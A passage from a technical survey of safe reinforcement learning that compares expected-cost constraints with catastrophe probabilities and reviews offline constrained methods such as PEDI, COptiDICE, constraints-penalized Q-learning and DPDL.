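Most offline theorems bound a discounted cost. Let T be the step of the first catastrophe, with T = ∞ if there is none, and suppose that only the first one costs anything. A run with a catastrophe at step T then has a total cost of γ^T, so

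J_c(π) = E(γ^T)

where γ^∞ counts as 0. This is smaller than the probability of ever having a catastrophe, unless all catastrophes happen at step 0. At γ = 0.99, a catastrophe at step 100 adds 0.37 to the total cost of its run, and one at step 1,000 adds 0.00004.

Over a fixed horizon the loss is limited. If T ≤ H then γ^T ≥ γ^H, so J_c(π) ≥ γ^H P(T ≤ H), and therefore

P(T ≤ H) ≤ J_c(π) / γ^H

For γ = 0.99 the correction looks like this:

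| Horizon H | Factor 1/γ^H | Bound on P(T ≤ H) if J_c ≤ 0.01 | Limit on J_c that ensures P(T ≤ H) ≤ 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 0.011 | 0.009 |
| 100 | 2.7 | 0.027 | 0.0037 |
| 300 | 20 | 0.20 | 0.0005 |
| 1,000 | 23,000 | none | 0.0000004 |

With J_c ≤ 0.01, the bound exceeds 1 from step 459 onwards. It can't be tightened without more information about when catastrophes happen. For example, a policy that is certain to cause a catastrophe at step 1,000 has J_c = 0.00004 and would pass a threshold of 0.0001.

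In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) trained a drone policy that acts 100 times a second in ten-second episodes, so an episode of 1,000 steps lasts only ten seconds. At γ = 0.99, the correction for one such episode would be the factor of 23,000.

One remedy is to discount the cost less than the reward. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the constraint its own discount factor. In a grid-world experiment, Geibel and Wysotzki used 0.9 for the reward and 1 for the risk, so that the risk was a true probability. They warn that learning may then oscillate, because the best policy for a weighted sum of reward and risk may need to change over time. Offline methods have another reason to keep a single γ, because the linear program for a CMDP describes reward and cost with one occupancy measure,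 which depends on γ.

As a compromise, Geibel and Wysotzki also tried an algorithm that learned with a discounted risk but used the undiscounted risk to decide how much weight the reward could have. On a 6 × 6 grid with a risk limit of 0.13, it found the same policy as the version that did not discount risk. An offline learner could do something similar by evaluating the final policy's cost with a larger discount factor, provided the log covers the later part of the run.

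Another option is to raise γ for everything. At γ = 0.999, the factor for 1,000 steps is again only 2.7. Under the bound from Jiang and Xie, keeping the error in J_c the same then requires 10,000 times as many tuples, if the coverage coefficient stays the same. The increase should be closer to 100 times for a catastrophe that incurs a cost of 1 only once, because Q_c then never exceeds 1, which removes one of the two factors of 1/(1−γ) from the error. Getting the same catastrophe bound at γ = 0.99 would instead require an error in J_c about 8,500 times smaller and, since n grows as 1/ε², about 70 million times as many tuples.

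### The exact reading: a random stopping time

Discounted cost is also an exact probability, though of a different event. Suppose that after every step the run stops with probability 1−γ, independently of everything else, and let K be its last step. The run reaches step t with probability γ^t. A catastrophe due at step T therefore happens before the run stops with probability γ^T, and averaging over T gives

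J_c(π) = P(T ≤ K)

An appendix to *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) contains an equivalent result that expresses the discounted cost as an average of the probabilities P(T ≤ h) over all horizons h. The weights are (1−γ)γ^h, the probabilities that K = h. A limit on J_c is therefore exactly a limit on this averaged probability, without the factor 1/γ^H.

At γ = 0.99, the random run lasts 100 steps on average, and only about one run in 23,000 reaches step 1,000. J_c is the right probability to use if real runs end in roughly this way. If a machine always runs for 1,000 steps, J_c mostly reflects the first few hundred.

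*Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, 2019) uses the same device to relate discounted totals to finite ones, but it gives the probability of reaching step t as γ^t(1−γ), which is the probability of stopping exactly at step t. The correct probability is γ^t, so the paper's formula has an extra factor of 1−γ. At γ = 0.99, that factor would make a catastrophe look 100 times less likely.

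### Charging every step, and the factor (1−γ)

The same kind of error can arise from how a cost function treats the time after a catastrophe. If an unsafe state is permanent and costs 1 at every step from T onwards, the discounted total is γ^T/(1−γ), so J_c is larger by a factor of 1/(1−γ) than if the catastrophe cost 1 only once. Multiplying all totals by (1−γ), as Ko and colleagues do, cancels this factor. But if the catastrophe costs 1 only once, the same multiplication makes the stated cost too small to read as a probability.

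The next table shows what a theorem with an upper limit of b implies about E(γ^T), the probability of a catastrophe before the random stopping time. The numbers in brackets are for b = 0.01 and γ = 0.99.

| Quantity that the theorem limits to b | Cost of 1 at the first unsafe step only | Cost of 1 at every step from then on |
|---|---|---|
| J_c | E(γ^T) ≤ b (0.01) | E(γ^T) ≤ (1−γ)b (0.0001) |
| (1−γ) J_c | E(γ^T) ≤ b/(1−γ) (1, so no information) | E(γ^T) ≤ b (0.01) |

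To get the probability of a catastrophe by step H, one still has to divide by γ^H.

In the machine example from the first section, with γ = 1/2, the always-run policy has J_c = 1 because it incurs a cost at every step from step 1 on. If only the first hot run incurred a cost, J_c would be 1/2, which is also the value of (1−γ)J_c under the original cost. Dividing 1/2 by γ^1 gives 1, the true probability that the policy runs the machine hot.

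If the system can leave the unsafe state, (1−γ)J_c is the discounted share of time it spends there. That share can be small even when every run includes a catastrophe. At γ = 0.99, a policy that is unsafe at step 0 of every run and safe afterwards has a share of 0.01. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2024) lists a mean-valued constraint alongside the discounted one. It has the same property because it limits the average cost per step. Over 1,000 steps, a limit of 0.001 allows one unsafe step in every run.

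### Repeated violations

When violations can recur, expected cost and probability may be far apart even without discounting. The exact relation is

E(N) = P(N ≥ 1) · E(N | N ≥ 1)

where the last factor is the average number of violations in runs that have any. A policy with a 10% chance of one violation and a policy with a 0.1% chance of 100 violations both have an expected cost of 0.1. Their probabilities of a violation differ by a factor of 100. A threshold of 0.05 excludes both, even though the second policy keeps 99.9% of its runs free of violations.

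Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023) stress in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* that a limit on expected cost can allow violations in every run, as long as their total stays within the threshold. Their example is a self-driving car, for which even one collision is unacceptable. Every run can contain a violation when the threshold on the expected undiscounted count is 1 or more, or when the threshold applies to the share of time spent in violation. But a threshold of 0.05 on the expected count limits the probability of any violation to 5%.

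The designer can remove the gap by adding one bit to the state that records whether a violation has already happened, and assigning a cost only to the first violation. The probability of at least one violation is then an expected cost in a slightly larger decision problem, so CMDP methods apply. Building the bit from a log requires whole trajectories, because a single tuple doesn't include what happened earlier.

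With the bit, violations after the first add no constraint cost, so the best policy may stop avoiding them. This is harmless if no second catastrophe can follow the first. For a vehicle that can hit a second pedestrian, counting every violation is better, even though it gives a looser bound on the probability of catastrophe.

Chen and colleagues bound the reward lost by limiting the expected number of violations, E(N), instead of the probability of any violation, P(N ≥ 1). Let p be the allowed probability of a violation, and use the same limit for E(N). The best policy with E(N) ≤ p can't earn more than the best policy with P(N ≥ 1) ≤ p, because E(N) ≤ p implies P(N ≥ 1) ≤ p. A policy with P(N ≥ 1) ≤ p has at most H+1 violations in each failed run, so its expected count is at most p(H+1), and it would meet the constraint on E(N) if the limit rose by pH. Raising the limit by that much increases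 the best achievable reward by at most λpH, where λ is the optimal Lagrange multiplier for the constraint on E(N) at the limit p. The loss of reward is therefore between 0 and λpH, provided the policy class can represent every policy. It is small when the constraint is easy to meet and λ is low.

### Graded costs give only Markov's inequality

Many cost functions measure severity on a scale, such as the overload on a power line or the distance from the centre of a lane. Their expectation isn't the probability of anything in particular. What remains is Markov's inequality. Let C be the total cost of a run and d a level that the designer considers dangerous. Runs with C ≥ d contribute at least d · P(C ≥ d) to the average, so

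P(C ≥ d) ≤ J_c(π) / d

With J_c = 0.1, the probability that the total cost is 1 or more is at most 10%, and the probability that it is 0.2 or more is at most 50%. The inequality gives no information for levels of 0.1 and below. It also doesn't distinguish one severe event from many mild ones with the same total cost.

To ensure that a total above d has probability at most p, it is enough to require that the expected total J_c be at most pd. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, measured how much reward is lost by using this substitute. In their simulated power network with a battery, the original constraint allowed the discounted total of line overloads to exceed 0.3 with probability at most 0.15, so the substitute requires an expected total of at most 0.045. With the true transition probabilities known, the best policy under the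 substitute earned 4.455, which is 0.2% less than the 4.464 earned by the best deterministic policy under the original constraint.

The loss was much larger in the synthetic task. The only cost there is 1, incurred on a single visit to a bad state, γ is 0.95, and the discounted total may exceed 0.5 with probability at most 0.13. Even with eight million samples for each state-action pair that had to be learned, the expected-cost method had an average return of 3.91, against 4.40 for the best policy under the original constraint. Its limit of 0.065 on expected cost comes from Markov's inequality, which counts every failed run as costing only 0.5. An early visit to the bad state costs nearly 1, so the limit allows early visits only about half as often as the original constraint does. Both methods also had to choose among 256 deterministic policies, which can make a tighter limit reduce the return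 more than it would if mixtures were allowed.

Because of discounting, a visit to the bad state at step 14 or later never breaks the constraint in this task (0.95^13 is 0.513 and 0.95^14 is 0.488). Few runs last that long, but in a longer task, most catastrophes could occur too late to violate a chance constraint on a discounted total.

### Constraining the probability itself

The direct alternative is to require P(T ≤ H) ≤ p (most papers write δ for p). According to *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, limits on expected cost are popular because they have the same structure as the reward objective, so existing theory and algorithms apply to them. An event defined over a whole run lacks this structure unless the state records enough of the past.

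Montenegro, Papini and colleagues (2024), in *Last-Iterate Global Convergence of Policy Gradients for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, consider expected cost a potentially unreliable measure of safe behaviour and chance constraints difficult to use. They place risk measures between the two, including conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost over the worst fraction α of runs. CVaR adds nothing to an expected-cost limit when the only cost is an undiscounted 1, incurred once if a catastrophe occurs. If the catastrophe has probability q below α, CVaR is q/α, so limiting it is equivalent to limiting q, which is the expected cost. Risk measures matter for graded or repeated costs.

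Paternain and colleagues replace the chance constraint with a stricter constraint on expected cost. Their first theorem shows that a whole run of H+1 steps is safe with probability at least 1 − p if the probability of being in the safe set, averaged over the steps, is at least 1 − p/(H+1). Multiplying both sides of this condition by H+1 and rearranging gives E(N) ≤ p, the inequality from the start of this section.

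Their second theorem covers discounted costs. Translated into expected cost, it requires

J_c(π) ≤ p γ^H

and concludes that the run stays safe through step H with probability at least 1−p. After step H it guarantees nothing. To ensure that such a policy exists, they assume one whose probability of ever leaving the safe set is at most p γ^H (1−γ). With p = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and H = 1,000, that is about four in a billion.

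Mestres and colleagues build on this work in an appendix to their paper. They divide the allowance p equally among the steps, so that an unsafe step costs 1 − p/(H+1) and a safe step costs −p/(H+1), and require the expected discounted total to be at most 0. In terms of the indicator cost, this means

J_c(π) ≤ ( p / (H+1) ) · Σ_{t=0}^{H} γ^t

where J_c counts unsafe steps up to H. Without discounting the right-hand side is p, and the chance constraint follows at once. With discounting, they bound the probability of any violation by the expected number of unsafe steps, and that number by J_c/γ^H. The result is

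P(T ≤ H) ≤ p · κ(γ), with κ(γ) = ( 1 − γ^{H+1} ) / ( (H+1)(1−γ) γ^H )

The excess over the intended probability is p(κ(γ) − 1), which goes to zero as γ approaches 1 for a fixed horizon H. At γ = 0.99 and H = 100, κ is about 1.7, so an intended 1% becomes 1.7%. At H = 1,000, κ is about 2,300, and the bound is useless because it exceeds 100%.

To restore the intended probability, Mestres and colleagues divide the allowance per step by κ(γ), which gives

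p γ^H (1−γ) / ( 1 − γ^{H+1} )

The discounted sum of this allowance over the steps is p γ^H. The second theorem of Paternain and colleagues gives the same limit, as does the simple correction by 1/γ^H.

Mestres and colleagues point out that these conditions are sufficient for the chance constraint but not equivalent to it. Suppose that p is 0.1, and that 5% of a policy's runs contain ten unsafe steps each and the rest contain none. Without discounting, the expected count is 0.5, so the policy fails the cumulative constraint even though it meets the chance constraint, which allows 10% of runs to be unsafe.

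The theory of Mestres and colleagues covers both kinds of constraint, but their robot experiments used the cumulative one. The direct version tended to stall learning, possibly because each run yields only a sparse signal, a single 0 or 1. They also smoothed the cost so that it rises as the robot approaches the edge of the safe set, and found that γ below 1 worked better in practice. The resulting guarantees were loose compared with the measured safety. So constraining expected cost can make practical sense even with a simulator.

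### Tracking the remaining budget

Lu and Yi instead keep the chance constraint, which limits the probability that the discounted total cost exceeds a budget d, and add the remaining budget to the state. This generalises the single bit that records a first violation. To keep the number of budget values finite, the method rounds the starting budget down and every cost up. It also reserves part of the budget for costs after a cut-off step. Any run that passes this rounded test also meets the original budget.

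The probability of running out of budget then satisfies a Bellman recursion. At step h, the probability from state s with remaining budget b is the average of the probabilities from the next states with the reduced budget. Since the transition probabilities are unknown, the algorithm draws n next states for every state-action pair and forms a set of plausible transition distributions around the observed frequencies. At every step of the recursion, it uses the distribution in this set that makes failure most likely. Lu and Yi call the resulting upper bound on the failure probability a Bellman distributional certificate.

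With high probability, the bound holds for all policies in the class at once, including one chosen after looking at the data. The proofs for Le and colleagues' algorithm lacked a step of this kind. The returned policy meets the chance constraint exactly, without an added ε. Up to logarithms, the total number of samples is

|S||A| · ( 1/((1−γ)³ε²) + 1/((1−γ)ρ²) )

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, ε is the allowed loss of reward and ρ is a safety margin. The reward comparison is with the best policy whose failure probability in the rounded test is at least ρ below the limit. Lu and Yi prove a matching lower bound.

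The theorem assumes that each state-action pair has only a few possible successors and that a solver can find the best certified policy. The second assumption is strong because finding the best deterministic policy under a discounted chance constraint is NP-hard.

### Which methods need fresh data

All of these algorithms collect data that a fixed log need not contain:

| Work | What the algorithm constrains | Source of its data |
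|---|---|---|
| Geibel and Wysotzki | Probability of reaching an error state | Simulated or real episodes during learning |
| Paternain and colleagues | Expected number or discounted sum of unsafe steps | Trajectories of the policies it learns |
| Chen and colleagues | Probability of any unsafe step | Trajectories of the current policy |
| Mestres and colleagues | Either of the last two | Independent rollouts at every update |
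| Lu and Yi, with a learned model | Probability of exceeding a cost budget | A simulator that returns next states for any state-action pair |
| Lu and Yi, without a model | The same probability | Rollouts for learning and fresh ones for a final check |

The inequalities hold for any policy, so they also apply in offline learning. An offline bound on J_c for an indicator cost therefore bounds the catastrophe probability after the corrections for horizon and scaling. The algorithms that constrain a whole-run event directly can't be used offline as they are, because Chen and colleagues and Mestres and colleagues estimate the probability and its gradient by running the current policy. With trajectories from a different policy, the natural substitute is to multiply the ratios of action probabilities over the whole run, which brings back the curse of horizon. Recording the first violation in the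 state avoids these products, because off-policy evaluation can then treat the probability as an ordinary expected cost.

Lu and Yi's model-based method comes closest to working from a log. A log with n independent next states for every state-action pair could replace their simulator, but few logs cover every pair. Their safety argument holds as long as each true transition distribution lies in its plausible set. For a pair missing from the log, that set could include every distribution, and the recursion would then assume the worst possible next state. This extension would reject policies that depend on unlogged actions in dangerous states. Lu and Yi don't develop it, and their sample bound doesn't cover it.

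Lu and Yi's model-free method ends with a check that has no offline counterpart. In the synthetic task, they trained on 168 million trajectories, then ran the selected policy another 602,267 times and observed a failure rate of 12.62%. Even with a margin of 0.175 percentage points, this was below the 13% limit, so they accepted the policy. The number of runs in the check depends on the margin and the desired confidence, not on the size of the state space or any function class.

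## 2021–2022: pessimistic estimates of reward and cost

The 2019 method estimates each policy's cost from the log and compares that estimate directly with the threshold. This is risky when the log contains few examples of an action. Suppose that running a hot machine causes a breakdown one time in ten, and that the log contains only five attempts. The probability that none of the five ended in a breakdown is 0.9^5, or 59%. In that case, fitted Q iteration assigns the action no cost, and fitted Q evaluation makes the same error because it uses the same five tuples. In *COptiDICE*, Lee, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) warn that relying on such a plain estimate, as Le and colleagues do, could lead to severe constraint violations once the policy runs.

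### The selection effect

This can happen even if every estimate is unbiased. Suppose τ is 0.25 and ten risky policies each have a true cost of 0.30. An eleventh, cautious policy has a true cost of 0.20 and earns less reward, but the log covers it better. The estimation errors are independent and normally distributed around zero. The learner picks the policy with the highest reward among those whose estimated cost is at most τ.

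| | Ten risky policies | Cautious policy |
|---|---|---|
| True cost | 0.30 each | 0.20 |
| Standard error of the estimate | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Chance that at least one appears allowed | 82% | almost 100% |
| The same, after adding two standard errors to each estimate | 1.3% | 99.9% |

Each risky policy has only a 16% chance of appearing allowed, but with ten of them the learner breaks the limit four times out of five. The estimated cost of the risky policy it picks averages 0.22. With 100 risky candidates, a violation is almost certain. Reinforcement learning has far more candidates than that, because policies can differ in every state. All the estimates come from one log, so their errors are correlated, which weakens the effect but doesn't remove it.

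Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, analysed the same problem for rewards and called it spurious correlation. Let ι(s, a) be the amount by which the estimated value of a pair falls short of its correct target, which is the reward plus the estimated value of the next state. In discounted form, the reward that a greedy policy π̂ loses compared with the best policy π⋆ is at most

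− E_π̂( Σ_t γ^t ι(s_t, a_t) ) + E_π⋆( Σ_t γ^t ι(s_t, a_t) )

The selection effect appears in the first term, which tends to be large and positive because the policy π̂ favors pairs with overestimated values, where ι is negative.

Jin and colleagues remove it by subtracting an uncertainty term u(s, a) that, with high probability, is at least as large as the error in the target. Then ι lies between 0 and 2u, so the first term cannot be positive and the loss is at most twice the discounted total of u along π⋆. *False Correlation Reduction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) states the same bound. Poorly covered actions that π⋆ never takes no longer add to it.

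### Pessimism for a constraint

For a cost, the dangerous error is an estimate that is too low, so the uncertainty term has the opposite sign. The learner works with r − u_r and c + u_c. If u_c bounds the error in every pair's target, the inflated estimate Ĵ_c satisfies

J_c(π) ≤ Ĵ_c(π) ≤ J_c(π) + 2 E_π( Σ_t γ^t u_c(s_t, a_t) )

If the left-hand inequality holds for all policies at once, any policy with Ĵ_c(π) ≤ τ meets the limit, however the learner found it, so the selection effect cannot cause a violation. The right-hand inequality bounds how far Ĵ_c(π) can exceed the true expected cost.

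The Lagrangian penalises a state-action pair by u_r for its uncertain reward and by λu_c for its uncertain cost. Both penalties steer the policy towards actions that the data covers well, but reward estimates should err low and cost estimates should err high. Many algorithms train two reward estimators and use the lower value to counteract overestimation. Xu, Zhan and Zhu (2021), in *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, do this for reward but not for cost, where using the lower value would make underestimation worse.

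Reward and cost need separate estimates because a single model of the environment cannot always be pessimistic about both. Suppose an action may lead to a state with high reward and high cost, but the log contains too little data to estimate how often. A low estimate of reward requires a low probability of reaching that state, while a high estimate of cost requires a high one, so no single transition probability gives both.

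### When no policy appears allowed

Inflated cost estimates can rule out every policy, including safe ones. In the machine example with τ = 1/4, the careful policy has a true cost of 0. If a lack of data raises its estimated cost to 0.3, it appears to break the limit, and all the other policies may too.

A policy π̄ that meets the constraint with Slater margin φ, so that J_c(π̄) ≤ τ − φ, still satisfies it under the pessimistic cost estimate if the estimate's inflation, 2E_π̄( Σ_t γ^t u_c ), is at most φ. Uncertainty terms typically shrink as 1/√n, so the amount of logged data needed grows as 1/φ². Inflation also reduces the remaining margin, which raises the upper bound on the Lagrange multiplier λ.

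When every policy's inflated cost estimate exceeds τ, the Lagrangian has no finite optimal multiplier. An algorithm with a cap on λ raises λ to the cap and mostly minimises the inflated cost. The resulting policy may be safe, but its cost estimate doesn't prove it. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (2021), which studies learning with fresh data, assumes a known policy whose cost is below τ by a known amount. An offline user with such a policy could fall back on it. Without one, the choices are to collect more data, loosen the threshold or accept a possible violation.

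### Pessimistic dual iteration

*Offline Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning via Pessimistic Dual Value Iteration* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) turned two-sided pessimism into an algorithm, Pessimistic Dual Iteration (PEDI), with a finite-sample guarantee. PEDI handles undiscounted runs of H steps, so J_c lies between 0 and H and no factor of (1−γ) appears.

Their problem is more general than a CMDP. Each step has D costs between 0 and 1, and the vector of expected totals must lie in a target set. The goal is to minimise a known convex function of these expected totals within that set. A CMDP is the special case in which one cost is 1 − r and the target set caps the others.

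PEDI minimises the loss in the objective plus ν times the distance to the target set, instead of imposing a hard constraint. Convex duality turns both parts into weighted sums of the D costs, whose weights the algorithm adjusts. For a CMDP this reduces to the Lagrangian, and with one constraint ν caps λ. With this formulation, PEDI always returns a policy, even if inflated costs put every policy outside the target set.

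Each of the K rounds has two steps:

1. The algorithm plans backwards from the last step. For every pair, it adds the estimated cost, the estimated future cost and the uncertainty terms for both, and caps the sum at the largest possible remaining cost. It then picks the action with the lowest weighted total.
2. It adjusts the weights by a subgradient step, which raises the weight on a cost whose inflated total is too high.

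As in the 2019 method, the result is an equal mixture of the policies from all rounds.

The uncertainty terms need a model of the environment with some structure. In the linear-kernel setting, the transition probabilities and expected costs are linear in known features:

P_h(s' | s, a) = ψ(s, a, s') · θ_h and c_h(s, a) = φ(s, a) · θ_h^c

The learner is given the feature maps ψ and φ (this φ is not the Slater margin) and estimates the vectors θ_h and θ_h^c by regression. The uncertainty is small for features that appear often in the log. In the special case of a finite table of states and actions, the uncertainty about a state-action pair's immediate cost is proportional to 1/√(1+m), where m is how many times the log contains the pair at that step. A pair that never appears gets the maximum remaining cost.

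The terms bound the errors in P and c themselves, so the bounds hold for every policy and every value function at once. The 2019 proof lacked this step.

### What PEDI guarantees

The theorem assumes that the target set is closed and convex, and that a vector of totals in the set stays in it when any total falls. The set must meet a geometric version of Slater's condition, with a constant ρ that is at least 2 and grows as the slack shrinks. The theorem also assumes that the logged costs and next states come from the actual decision process, but whoever collects the data may choose actions in any way, even by adapting them to earlier results.

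With ν = ρ and probability at least 1−δ, the loss of reward is at most ε_K + U, and

J_c(π̂) ≤ τ + (2/ρ)( ε_K + U )

The optimisation error ε_K shrinks as 1/√K. The other term comes from the data:

U = 2(1+ρ) √D · E_π⋆( Σ_h u_h(s_h, a_h) )

where u_h combines the uncertainty about costs and transitions, and π⋆ is the best policy that meets the constraint.

The bound on the cost of π̂ depends on how well the log covers a different policy, π⋆. The proof has three steps. The true costs of π̂ are at most its inflated costs. In each round, the planner finds a policy whose inflated weighted total is no higher than that of π⋆. The inflated costs of π⋆ exceed its true costs by at most twice its uncertainty.

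A small slack loosens the cost bound much less than the reward bound. Multiplying 2/ρ by 2(1+ρ) gives 4(1+1/ρ), which is never more than 6, so the data term in the cost bound is at most 6√D times the total uncertainty along π⋆. The same term in the reward bound grows without limit as the slack approaches zero.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues correctly say that their theorem assumes nothing about coverage, but the usefulness of its bound still depends on coverage. If π⋆ often takes actions that are missing from the log, U exceeds H and the inequality holds for any policy. If π⋆ visits each state–action pair at most C times as often as the behaviour policies do, for some constant C, U shrinks as 1/√N, where N is the number of logged trajectories.

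The inflated estimate can still be informative when the theorem's bound is vacuous. The cautious operator's log, for example, has no record of running a hot machine. The best mixture at τ = 1/4 uses that state-action pair, so the log doesn't cover π⋆. PEDI assigns the pair the maximum cost, and with enough data on the other pairs, the careful policy's inflated cost is below τ. A lemma in the paper shows that the average inflated cost over all rounds is at least the true cost of the returned mixture, so a user can compute that average and compare it with τ.

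The paper also proves that no algorithm can always avoid a loss of reward proportional to the uncertainty along π⋆. This lower bound means that PEDI is nearly optimal for reward in the linear-kernel setting. It does not cover constraint violations, so it leaves open whether an algorithm could reduce the excess cost to zero.

### COptiDICE: an upper estimate from density ratios

COptiDICE also uses an inflated cost but works directly with the density ratio w(s, a). It starts from the linear program for a CMDP and subtracts a penalty αE_D( f(w) ), where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. The penalty keeps the policy's occupancy close to the log. With one multiplier ν(s) for each flow equation, the program rewards a pair according to its advantage,

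e(s, a) = r(s, a) − λc(s, a) + γ E( ν(s') ) − ν(s)

and the best density ratio has a closed form:

w(s, a) = max( 0, (f')^(−1)( e(s, a)/α ) )

For f(x) = (x−1)²/2, the weight w is max(0, 1 + e/α), so pairs with a positive advantage get more weight than they have in the logged data, and pairs with an advantage of −α or lower get none. Substituting w back into the program leaves a single convex minimisation over λ and ν. Lee and colleagues prefer this to training a policy, a value function and a Lagrange multiplier against each other, which is often unstable.

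The ratio also gives a point estimate of cost, since E_D( w c ) approximates (1−γ)J_c. The first version of the algorithm raises λ when this estimate exceeds the limit. The full version uses an upper estimate instead. It reweights the logged tuples to make the average of w·c as high as possible, while keeping the new weights within a chosen Kullback–Leibler divergence ξ of the original log and satisfying the flow equations. With ξ = 0 the result is the point estimate, and a larger ξ gives a higher estimate.

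Lee and colleagues prove two propositions. One gives the closed form for w, and the other reduces the search for the worst reweighting to an unconstrained minimisation. Neither bounds the true cost of the learned policy.

The upper estimate comes from CoinDICE, a 2020 method with a proven confidence bound that becomes exact as the log grows. That result doesn't carry over to COptiDICE, because CoinDICE also searches over w, whereas COptiDICE keeps the w that its optimiser found, and because CoinDICE's bound is for a policy fixed in advance. In practice, ξ is a setting to tune, and the neural-network version adds a bias by estimating a logarithm from small batches.

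Reweighting also can't add events that aren't in the log, so the upper estimate from the cautious operator's log is 0 for any ξ. The policy is still safe in a finite table, because COptiDICE only picks actions that appear in the log. This argument doesn't apply to a neural network that generalises to actions outside the log.

### Constraints-penalized Q-learning

Xu and colleagues deal with actions missing from the log more directly by treating them as unsafe. They argue that the obvious approach, limiting both the estimated cost and the policy's distance from the log, can impose conflicting requirements. If half the log comes from an unsafe policy, staying close to the log means copying some unsafe actions.

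Their algorithm first trains a variational autoencoder, a neural network that models which actions the log contains in each state. It then samples actions from the current policy and flags those that look unlike the logged actions. When fitting Q_c, it adds a term, weighted by ζ, that raises the estimated cost of flagged actions until their average is 1.5 times the limit.

The estimated cost then works as a filter. The target for the reward estimate is

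r + γ E( 1[ Q_c(s', a') ≤ τ ] · Q_r(s', a') )

where the bracket is 1 if the next action appears allowed and 0 otherwise. Since rewards are non-negative, a disallowed action gets the lowest possible future value. The policy maximises the filtered reward, and there is no price λ. Xu and colleagues had tried an ordinary Lagrangian with the inflated costs, but it worked poorly.

The filter requires the expected future cost to be at most τ in every logged state, whereas a CMDP limits only the expected cost from the start. In the machine example, running a hot machine has a cost of at least 1, so the filter rules it out at τ = 1/4. This leaves only the careful policy, which earns less than the optimal mixture. If some rare state leads to a high cost under every policy, all actions there have a filtered value of zero, so the filter can't identify the safest one.

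The first theorem shows that the estimated cost of a state-action pair exceeds its true cost by ζ/2 times the expected discounted sum of ν/π_D from that pair onwards, where ν(a | s) is the distribution of flagged actions and π_D is the behaviour policy. If π_D gives a flagged action at most q times the probability that ν does, any ζ above 2qτ puts the action's estimated cost above the limit τ. But the theorem requires π_D to be positive wherever ν is, so it covers rare actions but not those that never occur in the log, which are the most dangerous case.

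The second theorem states that, after infinitely many iterations, the estimated cost in every logged state is at most τ, provided that at least one action passes the filter in each state. If the regressions were exact, the first theorem would make the estimate an upper bound on the true cost, so the true cost would also be at most τ. With a finite log, regression error can push the estimate below the true cost, and neither theorem bounds the difference, so the method has no finite-sample guarantee on J_c.

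### Underestimated costs in practice

Lee and colleagues observed the selection effect in 10,000 randomly generated CMDPs. They set a limit of 0.1 on (1−γ)J_c and collected logs with a policy whose cost, 0.09, was within the limit. One baseline estimated the transition probabilities from the log and solved the resulting linear program exactly. On small logs, the policy it produced exceeded the limit by a wide margin. When the logging policy's cost was 0.11, COptiDICE with the point estimate also exceeded the limit, while the version with the upper estimate generally met it.

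Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) measured the bias directly in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They studied off-policy training, in which the learner reuses data from its earlier policies but keeps collecting more. At intervals, they ran the current policy for 100 episodes and compared its average discounted cost with the estimated cost. For a standard primal-dual method (soft actor-critic with a Lagrange multiplier), the estimates were far too low on both example tasks, and the policies often exceeded the cost limit.

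Their explanation is the selection effect at the level of actions. Whenever λ is positive, training pushes the policy toward actions with a low estimated cost. If the estimates have random errors that average zero, the expected minimum of the estimates is at most the true minimum. The low value then enters the targets for earlier states, where the bias can build up. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) still named this bias as a common cause of violations.

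The proposed correction trains several cost networks on the same data from different initial weights, then uses the mean of their estimates plus k times their standard deviation as the cost estimate. Without the standard deviation term (k = 0), violations rose significantly, and on two tasks the final policy still exceeded the cost limit. A large k reduced the reward. Wu, Tang and colleagues therefore add a quadratic penalty that stabilizes the policy near the limit. As new data accumulate around that policy, the networks' estimates move closer together and the standard deviation term shrinks.

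The second half of the correction depends on fresh data, and the paper leaves fully offline use to future work. With a fixed log, no new observations can reduce the networks' disagreement about a rare action. That disagreement also only approximates uncertainty, and there is no proof that it covers the true cost. On one task with sparse costs, the upper estimate was not above the true cost early in training. The paper attributes this to the difficulty of learning values when costs are rare, as they also are when the cost is an indicator for a catastrophe.

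## 2022: zero violation and the least data it needs

PEDI's guarantee allows the expected cost to exceed the threshold by an amount that depends on the data. *A Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Method for Off-Policy Learning in CMDP* (Chen, Zhang and Wen, 2022) gives an algorithm that, with probability at least 1−δ, returns a policy whose expected cost J_c(π̂) is no greater than the threshold τ. The paper also proves a lower bound on the data that any offline algorithm needs, and shows that no algorithm can guarantee zero violation without a Slater margin.

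The algorithm is called deviation-controlled primal-dual learning (DPDL). It works on a finite table of states and actions, so it needs neither realizability nor completeness. The paper writes each constraint as an expected total that must be at least 0, made up of step values between −1 and 1. Giving each step the value (1−γ)τ − c turns this into J_c(π) ≤ τ, because an allowance of (1−γ)τ per step adds up to τ over a discounted run. Costs and the error ε then have the usual units, without the factor (1−γ), but the Slater margin includes it. In this section, φ means that some policy π̄ has

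J_c(π̄) ≤ τ − φ/(1−γ)

so φ is (1−γ) times the margin used in earlier sections.

### Deviation control

PEDI raises the estimated cost of state-action pairs that the log covers poorly. DPDL instead excludes policies that use such pairs too often. It searches only among occupancy measures whose density ratio w(s, a) = d(s, a)/d^D(s, a) is at most a chosen number ψ for every pair.

The cap ψ on the ratios w limits the sampling error of cost estimates. The reweighted estimate of (1−γ)J_c is the average of w·c over the log. With costs between 0 and 1, the variance of one term is at most E_D(w²), which is at most ψE_D(w) = ψ. Given the true ratios, the standard error over n tuples is at most √(ψ/n), even for a policy that uses state-action pairs that are rare in the log.

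A second limit requires the ratios of all pairs to add up to at most Nψ, where

N = min( |S||A|, |S| + m )

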